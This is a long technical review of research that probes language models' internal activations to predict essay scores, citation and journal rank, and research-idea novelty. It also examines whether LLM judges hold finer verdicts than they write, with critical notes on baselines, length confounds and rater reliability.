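| Predictor | Overall score | Organisation | Conventions | Average of all nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAES | 0.657 | 0.414 | 0.357 | 0.527 |
| KAES | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.476 | 0.594 |
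| Qwen3-0.6B, best head | 0.689 | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-8B, best head | 0.709 | 0.590 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, best head | 0.698 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.651 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, given only the essay | 0.579 | 0.412 | 0.374 | 0.527 |

Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes beat the earlier systems, even though the results appear to show this. They report only the best head, which they chose by its score on the test essays, and this inflates the result. If all 1,024 heads had a true agreement of 0.60, and their measured scores varied independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.015, the best head would score about 0.65 by luck alone. Real heads are not independent, so luck would add less. But heads also differ in how well they suit a particular new question, and a user without labels for that question couldn't know which one to pick. So the experiment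 shows that some heads contain information about scores on a new question, but not how accurately anyone could score that question in practice.

Chi and colleagues also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, which did worse. For Qwen3-8B, the networks averaged 0.554 across the eight questions, compared with 0.654 for the linear probes. The researchers conclude that the model represents the traits more or less linearly. This is weak evidence, because such a network can reproduce any linear probe exactly, so its lower scores are probably due to poor training or overfitting to the seven training questions.

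Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) offer better support for the same conclusion in *From Texts to Scores*. They probed eight models on two English datasets, ASAP++ and CSEE, and a Portuguese one, ENEM. Nonlinear probes improved on linear ones only slightly and inconsistently, so a linear probe could recover most of the information about scores that a nonlinear probe could. This information emerged gradually across the layers.

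The last row of the table shows that the probe's results depend on what the model reads besides the essay. Llama's average fell from about 0.65 to 0.57 when Chi and colleagues removed the essay question, to about 0.54 when they removed the instruction instead, and to 0.53 when they removed both. So the model's activations contain a good deal of information about an essay's score even without a request for an evaluation, but the request makes that information easier to read. Part of the drop from removing the instruction may be an artefact, because the probe then reads the end of the student's own text, which varies for reasons unrelated to quality. With the instruction in place, the last token is the same for every essay. Zuo and colleagues report that their results held across prompting strategies, which would be compatible with these findings if all of those strategies asked for a score.

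### Transfer between questions and rubrics

Training on more labelled essays did not always help. When Chi and colleagues left question 7 out of the training data for Llama, agreement on question 8 rose by 23% for conventions and by 14% for content. The largest loss was 3%, for content on question 3. Perhaps the raters of question 7 applied a different standard, or the model represents good answers to it differently.

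Zuo and colleagues also found partial transfer across questions, even though the rubrics differed. They identified "essay scoring neurons", which are single units whose activations correlate strongly with essay scores, and found that these units were sensitive to targeted intervention.

To compare traits and questions directly, Chi and colleagues extended the difference of means to graded scores. They averaged the activations at each score level, subtracted the lower average from the higher one for every pair of levels, and added up the differences. With four levels, this gives

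v = 3μ₄ + μ₃ − μ₂ − 3μ₁,

where μ₄ is the average activation of essays that scored 4, and so on. The top and bottom levels count most. They often contain the fewest essays, so a handful of unusual ones can tilt the direction.

For five of the eight questions, the directions for different traits had average cosine similarities above 0.8. For the other three, the average ranged from about 0.6 to above 0.85, depending on the model. Similarities between directions for the same trait on different questions mostly stayed above 0.7 for language and narrativity, but were scattered or low for other traits. Chi and colleagues conclude that models adapt their "evaluation perspectives" to the trait and the type of essay.

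The pattern could also come from the raters. If raters give high marks for everything to essays they like, mostly the same essays will score high on organisation and content, and the directions for the two traits will nearly coincide whatever the model represents. If raters used different rubrics for two questions, the directions for one trait will differ between the questions. Directions fitted to raters' scores therefore can't distinguish how the model evaluates essays from how the raters scored them.

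### Essay length

Li and Ng (2026) note in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* that there is little analysis of why essay scorers work on new questions. One obvious possibility is that they rely on length. Jeon and Strube (2021) found in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* that length and score correlate at 0.70 on average across the ASAP questions. The correlation was 0.59 on essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants.

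Jeon and Strube also tested how much a scorer could gain from length. Many neural scorers of the time produced a vector for each word and then averaged the vectors. Averaging hides essay length because it divides the sum by the number of words. Jeon and Strube instead divided by the average length of essays on the same question, which left short essays with smaller vectors. On ASAP, this change raised the κ of a simple network from 0.736 to 0.766, about equal to the 0.764 of more elaborate neural systems. On TOEFL, where length predicts the score less well, it made no real difference.

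The change also made no difference on ASAP when Jeon and Strube used XLNet, a pretrained language model, which scored about 0.77 either way. They take this as support for the view that pretrained models learn linguistic features from text. But XLNet's vectors may already have contained information about length, in which case the change gave the scorer no new information.

These scorers were trained on essays answering the same question, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Chi and colleagues. The correlation of 0.70 is still useful for comparison, because a predictor's κ equals its correlation with the raters' scores when its scores have the same mean and spread as theirs. A score based only on length could therefore reach a κ of about 0.70 on a typical ASAP question, close to the 0.709 that the best heads of Qwen3-8B averaged on overall scores. This comparison favours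 length, because matching the mean and spread requires some knowledge of how long answers to the new question are and how the raters scored them. But Chi and colleagues report no length baseline, so it is unknown how much of the 0.709 reflects anything other than length.

Length is some evidence of writing proficiency, though Jeon and Strube call it irrelevant. In a timed exam, fluent writers produce more text, and a longer answer has room for more reasons and examples. A probe that tracked only length would still be a bad measure of quality, since a student could raise the score by writing the same paragraph twice.

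Zuo and colleagues also found that the scoring neurons tend to lie in deeper layers for longer essays. This could be because assessing a longer text takes more processing. The finding does not show whether the neurons themselves respond to length.

### Whether models keep the criteria apart

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, used far fewer essays but edited some of them to change one criterion at a time. They gave 75 answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan, to 25 open models with up to 10 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. For each layer and each of the test's three tasks, they fitted a ridge regression to the activations at the point where the model would write its score. They predicted each answer's score with a regression fitted to the other answers.

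They evaluated the probes with R², the share of the variation in the raters' scores that a probe predicts. A probe with an R² of 0 does no better than guessing the average score every time. To check that the probes weren't fitting noise, they shuffled the scores 1,000 times and repeated the procedure each time, correcting for having picked the best layer.

| Task | Answers | Average length | Mean R² at the best layer | Models that beat shuffled scores |
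|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Email giving an opinion | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Full essay | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak result on short answers to fewer answers, less text and a coarser scoring scale. With so few answers and thousands of numbers per activation, the shuffling test is essential. However, a probe that tracked only length could still pass, because shuffling the scores breaks their link with length as well as with quality.

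The models' own scores agreed with the raters much less well. Across the 75 answers, the median correlation was 0.41, and no model reached 0.8. The probes also recovered less information from the last layer, where R² was typically about a third lower than at the best layer and was below zero in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task. So, at least in base models, a probe fitted to raters' scores can predict those scores even when the model's own score does not.

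Huang and colleagues then looked for separate directions for six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. They had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite 26 good answers so that each version was worse on one criterion. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in a grammar version and "Three tuors will be given" in a spelling version. Two trained raters correctly identified the intended criterion in all 104 rewritten answers. The researchers computed each criterion's direction as the difference between the mean activations of the original answers and of the versions damaged on that criterion.

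This avoids a weakness of the ASAP directions. The label for each pair comes from the edit, so raters can't blur the criteria by letting one overall impression affect every mark. In the two longer tasks, the directions were partly separate. After a correction for noise, grammar had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with vocabulary, 0.39 with cohesion and −0.10 with relevance of the argument. In the short answers, the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable, perhaps because damaging one also does some damage to the other.

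Huang and colleagues next tested whether each direction controlled its own criterion. They added a direction while the model was scoring a damaged answer and measured the change in the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the model's probability for each. Five of the six directions raised the expected score, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on scales that go up to 5 or 6. But when an answer had damaged grammar, adding the grammar direction was hardly better than adding the direction for another criterion. Over all the combinations, the matching direction was better by 0.007 points, less than 2% of its effect.

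The effect came mostly from a component that all the directions share. When the researchers removed it, what remained of each direction no longer raised the score. So in these models, a criterion can have its own direction without separately affecting the score.

Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may merge criteria that the rubric separates, or it may reproduce the halo effect, the well-documented tendency of human raters to let an overall impression affect their score on every criterion. They couldn't tell these apart because their raters gave only overall scores.

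The shared component may also reflect surface features more than overall quality. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest of the six, while the direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect on the score, even though it was among the most distinct. The direction the ridge probe learned from the raters' overall scores raised the model's score by only 0.13 points on average, and by less than the directions from damaged answers at every strength tested. Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap between regression and difference-of-means directions for truth, but here the two kinds of direction also came from different texts.

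### Predicting citations and journal rank

A ridge probe's weights do not show which features of an essay it relies on. McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, used sparse autoencoders to get predictors that people can inspect. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features, chosen from thousands. It computes

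f = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation and g sets small values to zero, and then reconstructs h from f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The researchers took 38,639 computer science papers and collected three labels for each:

- the number of citations the paper received in five years
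- the SJR value of its journal, which counts citations to the journal and gives more weight to those from prestigious journals
- the h-index of its journal, the largest number h such that the journal has published h articles with at least h citations each

For each label, they kept only the top and bottom quarters and tried to tell the two apart, so guessing would be right half the time. They used two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They had each model write a three-sentence summary of each paper, then averaged the features over all the tokens in the summary. They fixed the number of sentences to keep the length of the text from distorting the averages. They then trained decision trees, which classify a paper through a series of yes-or-no questions about its feature values, and tested them on 30% of the papers. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often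 used to classify text.

| Label | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Average | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 67% | 72% | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| Journal SJR | 76% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Journal h-index | 71% | 74% | 75% | 73% | 83% |

These accuracies are higher than they would be on a full range of papers, because the middle half is missing. Under the usual normality assumptions, 68% accuracy on the two extremes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictor and the citation ranking. The same predictor would be about 61% accurate at sorting all papers into the more and less cited halves.

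BERT did much better on the journal labels than on citations, but this may have more to do with recognising journals than with judging quality. Every paper in a journal gets the same SJR and h-index, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the journal from its topics. McCoubrey and colleagues describe a simple 70:30 split of the papers. If papers from the same journal were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have learned which topics belong to highly ranked journals. Splitting the data by journal would remove this shortcut.

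### Quality or attention

McCoubrey and colleagues checked which features their trees relied on. For citations, a feature for surveys and literature reviews appeared in all three settings. It tended to go with more citations, as they expected. Names of technologies, such as big data, cloud computing and the internet of things, also mattered. Other features seemed to concern academic style or methodological detail. One was hard to interpret but probably related to text length, even though the number of sentences was fixed.

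A survey can attract many citations because later authors can cite it instead of fifty separate papers, even if it is no better than the papers it covers. Naming a fashionable technology in a paper's title helps people searching for that technology find the paper. McCoubrey and colleagues acknowledge that the main themes in their citation results are closely linked to discoverability, or how easily other researchers can find and reuse a paper. A rule that rewards "big data" might also fail on papers from a decade when researchers search for something else.

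The most prominent features for journal SJR concerned the field of research, including wireless communication, electricity grids, computer vision and management. SJR adjusts for subject area, but McCoubrey and colleagues suggest that it still favours fields whose prestigious journals often cite one another. The h-index favours large journals, since a journal with only 20 articles can't have an h-index above 20. A predictor that has learned which fields have large or prestigious journals can do well on these labels without distinguishing good papers from bad ones in the same field.

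The names of the features are also uncertain. McCoubrey and colleagues describe the same autoencoder feature, 12691 in the smaller model, as "terms and phrases used in physics" in their citation results, "academic style language" in the SJR results and "complex academic language" in the h-index results. They note that people assign these labels and may introduce subjectivity. The choice of label affects the conclusion, because a feature that responds to physics vocabulary would suggest that the tree uses topic, while one that responds to complex language would suggest that it uses style.

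McCoubrey and colleagues still conclude that the models encode "a rich and multidimensional representation of scientific quality". Their experiment shows only that Gemma represents whether a text concerns a survey, a clinical trial or a mobile network, and that the decision tree learned from the labels that some of these go with high rank. With different labels, a tree could use the same features to predict whether a paper came from industry or a university, which would not show that Gemma has a concept of scientific quality. Testing for such a concept would require papers that match in topic, type and journal but differ in quality.

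### Rigour

The more promising-looking features for journal SJR included randomised controlled trials, correlations in data and statistical terminology, while those for h-index included qualitative research methods and data analysis. McCoubrey and colleagues suggest that these features capture methodological rigour, and that the model implicitly recognises good academic practice.

A feature for randomised trials shows only that the text mentions one, even if the trial was badly run. The trees also lacked the details that determine whether a study is sound, because McCoubrey and colleagues describe each publication by its title and abstract, and the features come from a three-sentence summary. A researcher who runs a new method ten times and the older method only once is unlikely to say so in the abstract. At best, these features distinguish kinds of method, some of which are more common in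 highly ranked journals.

None of these essay or paper studies trained a probe on labels for rigour itself. Reviewers at some conferences score soundness separately, and those scores would be closer to rigour than journal rank is, but a probe trained on them would also learn the reviewers' oversights. Researchers could run a cleaner test by breaking one step in each of a set of valid proofs and leaving the prose alone, much as Huang and colleagues made essays worse on one criterion at a time. The labels would then have a ground truth, and the two versions of each proof would differ little in length or style.

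Such a probe could work only if the model's activations encoded the broken step, and detecting a broken step is much harder than detecting a misspelled word. The BESTEP results give some reason for caution. Relevance of the argument is probably the closest of the six criteria to rigour, and its direction was the only one that did not raise the score. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the models represent that criterion poorly or whether changing the score on it requires more than changing surface features of language.

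## Reading a verdict from a model that has been asked to judge

Asking a language model to score a text requires no labelled examples and no access to its activations. Some researchers probe LLM judges anyway, partly because the scores that judges write are coarse and unstable. Some also suspect that a judge's activations contain a better verdict than its written answer.

### Clustered, tied and unstable scores

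In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Each judge scored every answer ten times, sampling tokens with the usual randomness. The most consistent judges gave an answer their most common score for that answer 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%.

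A judge that always writes its most probable score would avoid this problem, but its scores would still cluster. On a ten-point scale, the preferred answers usually got more than 8, and two of the steadiest judges gave even the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. Clustering leads to ties, which make the scores of little use for picking the best of several answers. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B gave tied scores in 69% of pairs.

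### Three finer readouts

Girrbach and colleagues compared three ways to get a finer score. Each reads the model just before it writes its verdict, so the same input always gives the same score.

The first is a probability-weighted score. The judge has to rate the answer with a single number, and the score is

S = Σ k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability the model gives to writing the number k. Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the scores 7, 8 and 9 for one answer, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for another. The most probable score is 7 for both answers, but the weighted scores are 7.6 and 7.7.

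The second readout is the probability of "yes" after a prompt asking whether the answer is good. The third is a linear probe on the activation at that point, trained to separate good answers from bad ones.

The probe is the only one of the three that needs labels. One set of labels came from GPT-4's preferences. For another, the researchers labelled answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad, without anyone judging the answers themselves. They also considered people's votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but found them too weak a signal to be useful.

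They ran all three readouts on Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, among other models:

| Judge | Readout | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with ratings | Agreement with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Written score out of 10 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 | Probability-weighted score | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 | Probability of "yes" | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | Probe, GPT-4 labels | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
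| Qwen3 14B | Written score out of 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | Probability-weighted score | 0.64 | 0.29 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | Probability of "yes" | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | Probe, GPT-4 labels | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Accuracy on pairs is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties between written scores broken at random. The correlations are averages over seven sets of ratings. The last column is the rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ordering of answers from 22 models.

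For Phi-4, the weighted score did as well as the probe on pairs and better on ratings, without using any labels. Most of what the probe recovered was probably present in the output probabilities but lost when the model wrote down a single number. The probe was more useful for Qwen3 14B, whose weighted scores were poor. Both probes correlated less well with ratings than written scores did, perhaps because training on good and bad labels pushes scores towards the extremes.

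An error in the prompt may have put the written scores at a disadvantage. The published prompt for the ten-point scale describes ten levels but tells the judge to write an integer between 1 and 5. The error may be only in the paper, since the judges did give scores above 8.

Many of the reference labels also come from GPT-4. On BiGGen Bench, which has both GPT-4 and human ratings, the Phi-4 probe correlated at 0.74 with GPT-4's ratings and at 0.49 with the human ratings. Phi-4's written scores correlated at 0.72 and 0.44. This gap did not appear on FLASK, the other benchmark with both kinds of rating.

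Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar gap with 42 LLM judges and eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the agreement among people. On the one rubric with a verifiable answer, most of the gap closed. So on subjective questions, a readout that gets closer to the judges' shared verdict won't necessarily get closer to people's verdicts.

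### When a probe beats the written verdict

Probes outperform the judges' own verdicts by the most on a benchmark designed to mislead judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse of two answers looks better on the surface. Even averaged over both orders of presentation, the judges' verdicts were correct only 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

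A rule that always picks the shorter answer reaches 79.9% on this benchmark, so the probes could have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram refitted the probes after removing the influence of nine surface features, including length and position. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This control covers only the features they measured, but it shows that the activations contained information about which answer was better that was missing from the verdicts.

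The gains were much smaller on ordinary preferences. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 69.7% for the order-averaged verdict to 75.6% for the probe. On the arena benchmark, it rose from 61.6% to 63.1%, and on HH-RLHF it fell from 58.2% to 55.5%. Across all eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the raw verdict was larger where answer length alone predicted the label better (a rank correlation of 0.90). The probes had no advantage on two further tasks, in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

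### Think-Probe-Respond

Scoring the novelty of a research idea is a task of that last kind, with one idea and one rubric, but Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, report a large gain from probing. They first asked six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to score ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely identified ideas that reviewers had scored at either extreme.

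Their method has three steps:

1. An open model reads the idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers, then reasons about the idea's novelty. The prompt describes the five levels in words, without numbers, so that the model does not anchor on a score.
2. When the reasoning ends, the researchers take the last layer's activation at the final token. A logistic regression trained on reviewers' scores predicts one of the five levels from it.
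3. They add the description of that level to the model's text, and the model continues by writing a justification for it.

They tested the method on nine open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and compared it with seven ways of prompting and with fine-tuning on the same training data. For every model, the method had the highest macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the reviewers. On average it beat the best alternative by 22.3% in relative terms, which is roughly four points, since its own scores average about 22 out of 100.

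Schopf and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between "latent belief and expressed judgment". In their view, the models assess an idea's novelty accurately while reasoning, but then answer with a safe middle score.

### How the novelty scores were made

The ideas and scores come from RINoBench, a benchmark that Schopf and Färber (2026) introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?*. They collected 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. About three reviewers scored each paper on two scales, "Technical Novelty and Significance" and "Empirical Novelty and Significance". Schopf and Färber dropped every paper on which any two of these scores differed by more than one point, which left 3,535. They averaged each remaining paper's scores and sorted the averages into five levels.

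A language model then condensed each paper into a short idea with a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained, with 1,104 for training and 277 for testing. The test set has 15 ideas at level 1, 60 at level 2, 87 at level 3, 81 at level 4 and 34 at level 5.

The labels in this benchmark are therefore only an indirect measure of an idea's novelty. The reviewers scored novelty and significance together, and they judged the whole paper, including its experiments, whereas the model was given a summary written by another model. That summary drew on the reviewers' summaries as well as the title and abstract, so it may contain traces of their opinions. Because disputed papers were removed, the labels also suggest more agreement about novelty than reviewers usually have.

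### What guessing would score

F1 measures agreement for one level at a time:

F1 = 2c / (n + m),

where n is the number of ideas that have the level as their label, m is the number of ideas that a system assigns to it, and c is the number that are in both groups. Macro-F1 is the average over the five levels, usually multiplied by 100. Each level counts equally, so the 15 ideas at level 1 matter as much as the 87 at level 3.

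Suppose a system ignores the ideas and guesses each level as often as it occurs among the N = 277 labels. Then m is about equal to n, and a fraction n/N of its guesses for that level are right by luck. This gives c = n²/N, and therefore

F1 = 2(n²/N) / (2n) = n/N.

The five values of n/N add up to 1, so their average is 1/5. Guessing in proportion to the frequencies therefore scores about 20, no matter how the ideas are spread over the levels.

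The same formula gives the expected score of other ways to guess. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the assigned level and the label, also follows from the counts:

| System | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Guess 3 or 4 with equal probability | 15.1 | 0.95 |
| Guess all five levels equally often | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Guess in proportion to the frequencies | 20.0 | 1.20 |
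| Six commercial models, asked for a score | 15–17 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Think-Probe-Respond, nine open models | 20.0–25.2 | 1.0–1.1 |

By macro-F1, the commercial models did little better than choosing between 3 and 4 at random. If the gain of 22.3% is taken at face value, the best alternatives to the probe averaged only about 18, which is less than guessing each level in proportion to its frequency would score. A system can therefore beat them without any information about novelty, by using the extreme levels about as often as the reviewers did. Logistic regression learns those frequencies from its training labels, so we should expect more balanced predictions from the probe even if the activations contain nothing relevant.

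Chance also affects the scores because there are so few test ideas. For random guesses that match the label frequencies exactly, the standard deviation of macro-F1 is √(4/276)/5, or 2.4 points. Only the best of the nine models, Gemma-3-27B at 25.2, is more than two standard deviations above 20, and the best of nine random guessers would score at least that high about one time in eight.

The average over the nine models, 22.3, is harder to attribute to chance. If the nine results were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.8, so 22.3 would be almost three standard deviations above chance. But the results are not independent, because all nine probes were trained on the same labels and tested on the same 277 ideas.

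Schopf and colleagues also compared ten positions on those test ideas to choose where to probe. Averaged over the nine models, the first token of the reasoning scores 20.0, before the model has reasoned about anything. The last token of the reasoning scores 22.3, and the other eight positions, which are between those two tokens or in the final response, score 18.2 to 19.6. The three positions between the first and last reasoning tokens score lower than the first, so the averages do not rise gradually, although the researchers conclude that information about novelty emerges progressively as the model reasons.

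Mean absolute error was no lower than the 0.9 to 1.0 obtained by asking the same open models for a score. Schopf and colleagues object that this measure favours systems that stay near the middle of the scale, and they are right, since always guessing 3 gives 0.86. Macro-F1 has a different fault, because it penalises rating a level-1 idea 5 no more than rating it 2. Quadratic weighted kappa, which is used for essay scores, would avoid both problems, since it penalises large errors more and gives constant answers a score of 0.

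The probe's error is slightly below the 1.20 expected from guessing scores in proportion to their frequencies. This may reflect a weak signal, or just fewer guesses at the extremes. A probe trained on shuffled labels would show how well a probe can do from the frequencies alone, but Schopf and colleagues report neither this control nor a chance baseline. Their results are consistent with the final activation containing a little information about the reviewers' scores, but are far from showing that it contains an accurate hidden judgement.

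### Whether the models hold back a belief

The models' written justifications are the other evidence for a latent belief. Those from the commercial models contained 65–80% of the reference justifications' points about earlier work and 61–70% of their points about what was new. Schopf and colleagues infer that the models often have more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect.

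But two people can list the same points and weigh them differently. One example from Schopf and colleagues is the idea of using neural networks to learn Green's functions, a tool for solving differential equations. The reviewers' scores put it at level 1, on the grounds that it offered no new aspects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the idea's core components were well established but that combining them was "somewhat novel", and scored it 3. The rubric describes level 3 in almost the same words, as an idea that may combine known approaches in new ways. The model's score therefore matches its written reasoning, even though it differs from the reviewers' score.

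Middle scores can also express uncertainty. If someone thinks reviewers were equally likely to have chosen any of the five levels, answering 3 gives an average error of 1.2 levels, compared with 2 for answering 1 or 5. Models with no strong view of an idea would produce the same pattern as models that concealed a strong view.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) suggests that LLM judges apply a different standard of novelty from experts. The study paired each of 50 research questions reconstructed from published papers with the best of five that GPT-5.5 had written from the same background. Two experts and two LLM judges then decided which question in each pair was less obvious. One expert chose the published paper's question in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the LLM judges, chose GPT-5.5's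 question in 82%. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs, while Gemini agreed with one expert on 22% and with the other on 40%.

Finer verdicts did not bring the judges closer to the experts. In the full benchmark, when the judges scored questions one at a time, 59% of the comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the published papers were ties on this criterion, and GPT-5.5 won 27%. When the judges compared questions side by side, ties fell to 37% and GPT-5.5 won 49%. If the judges' preferences had matched the experts' and coarse scores had only hidden the match, the published questions should have gained from the drop in ties.

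### Revealing a verdict or relearning it

A probe can agree with raters better than the model's written scores do for two reasons. The model may have reached a verdict that its written score distorts, and the probe recovers that verdict. Or the activations may only encode features of the text, such as its topic and methods, and the regression learns from the raters' labels which features tend to get high scores. In the second case, the probe can match the raters even if the model has not formed a verdict.

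*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) openly takes the second approach, which can be useful. It starts from people's ratings and works out what change to a judge's activations would bring its scores closer to them. It then learns to predict such changes for new texts, while the judge stays frozen. The method had the highest correlation with aggregate human scores of the tested methods that left the judge frozen. Because it improves agreement by correcting for the difference between the judge and the raters, better agreement with raters is not evidence that a method has found the judge's own verdict.

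The results of Girrbach and colleagues look more favourable to the first explanation. Their Phi-4 probe was 80% accurate on pairs when trained on GPT-4's preferences and 79% when trained only to separate strong models' answers from weak models'. The choice of labels made little difference, as we would expect if both probes recovered the judge's own sense of quality. But GPT-4 probably prefers strong models' answers too, so both probes may have learned much the same mapping from their labels.

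Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: a probe can predict the preferred answer from a judge's activations, changing those activations changes the verdict, and the judge used this information to reach its verdict. They claim evidence for only the first two. *Think-Probe-Respond* offers evidence only of the first kind. The probe's prediction affects the justification only because the researchers write it into the text.

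To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to train a probe on the model's own verdicts, collected without the option of a middle score. They could show the model pairs of ideas in both orders, ask which idea is more novel, and keep only the choices that stay the same. They would then fit one probe to these choices and another to the reviewers' scores, using the same activations from the model's reasoning about single ideas. Finally, they would use both probes to rank new ideas whose reviewer scores were not used in training.

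If the model's activations encode an accurate verdict that its written scores don't reflect, the probe trained on the model's own choices should match the reviewers' judgements clearly better than the written scores do, and about as well as the probe trained on those judgements. If only the probe trained on the reviewers' judgements matches them, it has learned their standard from the labels. If neither probe does, that would suggest the activations contain little about novelty as these reviewers understood it.

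Pairwise choices can also be biased, as LLMBar shows, so the researchers would need a second check if the first probe failed. They could relabel the training ideas by a different standard, such as one that counts new applications of known methods as highly novel. A probe that recovers a fixed verdict should fit the new labels poorly where they conflict with the old ones, while a probe that learns a mapping from labels should fit either set. Other approaches find a direction without any rater's labels, or intervene on the verdict directly.

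## What averaging raters who disagree does to a direction

Most of the essay and novelty labels in these experiments combine the scores of two or three raters. This makes sense if raters disagree because of random errors, which partly cancel. If they disagree because they value different things, a probe trained on the averages learns a standard that may belong to none of them.

### Disagreement as noise

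Classical test theory, a standard account of measurement error in psychology and education, treats every score as a true score plus an error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies it to essays. An essay's true score t is the average it would get from the whole population of raters. The errors e are zero on average, unrelated to t and independent between raters. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

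ρ = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e)).

If all raters are equally prone to error, ρ equals the correlation between two raters' scores, because the true score is all that their scores have in common.

Averaging over k raters leaves var(t) unchanged and divides var(e) by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56.

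A probe that recovered every true score exactly would correlate with these averages at only √ρₖ, because the averages still contain errors. This noise ceiling is 0.75 in this example. A probe that correlates at 0.45 with the averages therefore has an estimated correlation of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 with the true scores. With only one rater per text, the ceiling would be 0.55 and the same probe would correlate at only 0.33. So two studies with different numbers of raters per text can report different correlations for equally good probes.

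Noise of this kind makes a direction less precise but does not bias it. The errors are unrelated to the activations, so with enough texts, a probe trained on single ratings approaches the same direction as one trained on true scores. With 3,000 training ratings, researchers will usually do better rating 3,000 texts once each than 1,000 texts three times each. Extra ratings per text are more useful in the test set, where they raise the ceiling on a probe's measured performance.

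Dropping the texts on which raters disagree improves the labels less than it seems to. RINoBench, the novelty benchmark, lost 45% of its papers this way. If rating errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every paper, the average of three scores is statistically independent of their spread. The average score from three raters who agree is then no closer to the true score than the average from three who disagree, so the filter raises the measured agreement without making the labels more accurate.

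The filter does help if some texts are harder to score than others, and there is evidence that they are. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed more about texts that the students also disagreed about, and clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement. A filter would remove many of these ambiguous texts, but the results would then be little evidence of how a probe handles them.

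### How much raters agree

Uto estimated ceilings for two essay collections. One is ASAP, the American school essays that Chi and colleagues used for their probes. The other is ELLIPSE, which has essays by English learners and separate scores for six traits. All the figures are quadratic weighted kappas, averaged over essay questions or traits:

| Comparison | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.754 | 0.501 |
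| A system with one rater's error, with the average of two raters | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| A perfect predictor of true scores, with the average of two raters | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT, with the average of two raters | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger scoring system | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, even BERT exceeds the agreement between two raters, which researchers often treat as the highest score a system could reach. This is possible because the average of two raters' scores contains less error than either score alone. The stronger systems may be about as accurate as a single rater, though their figures come from slightly different test conditions.

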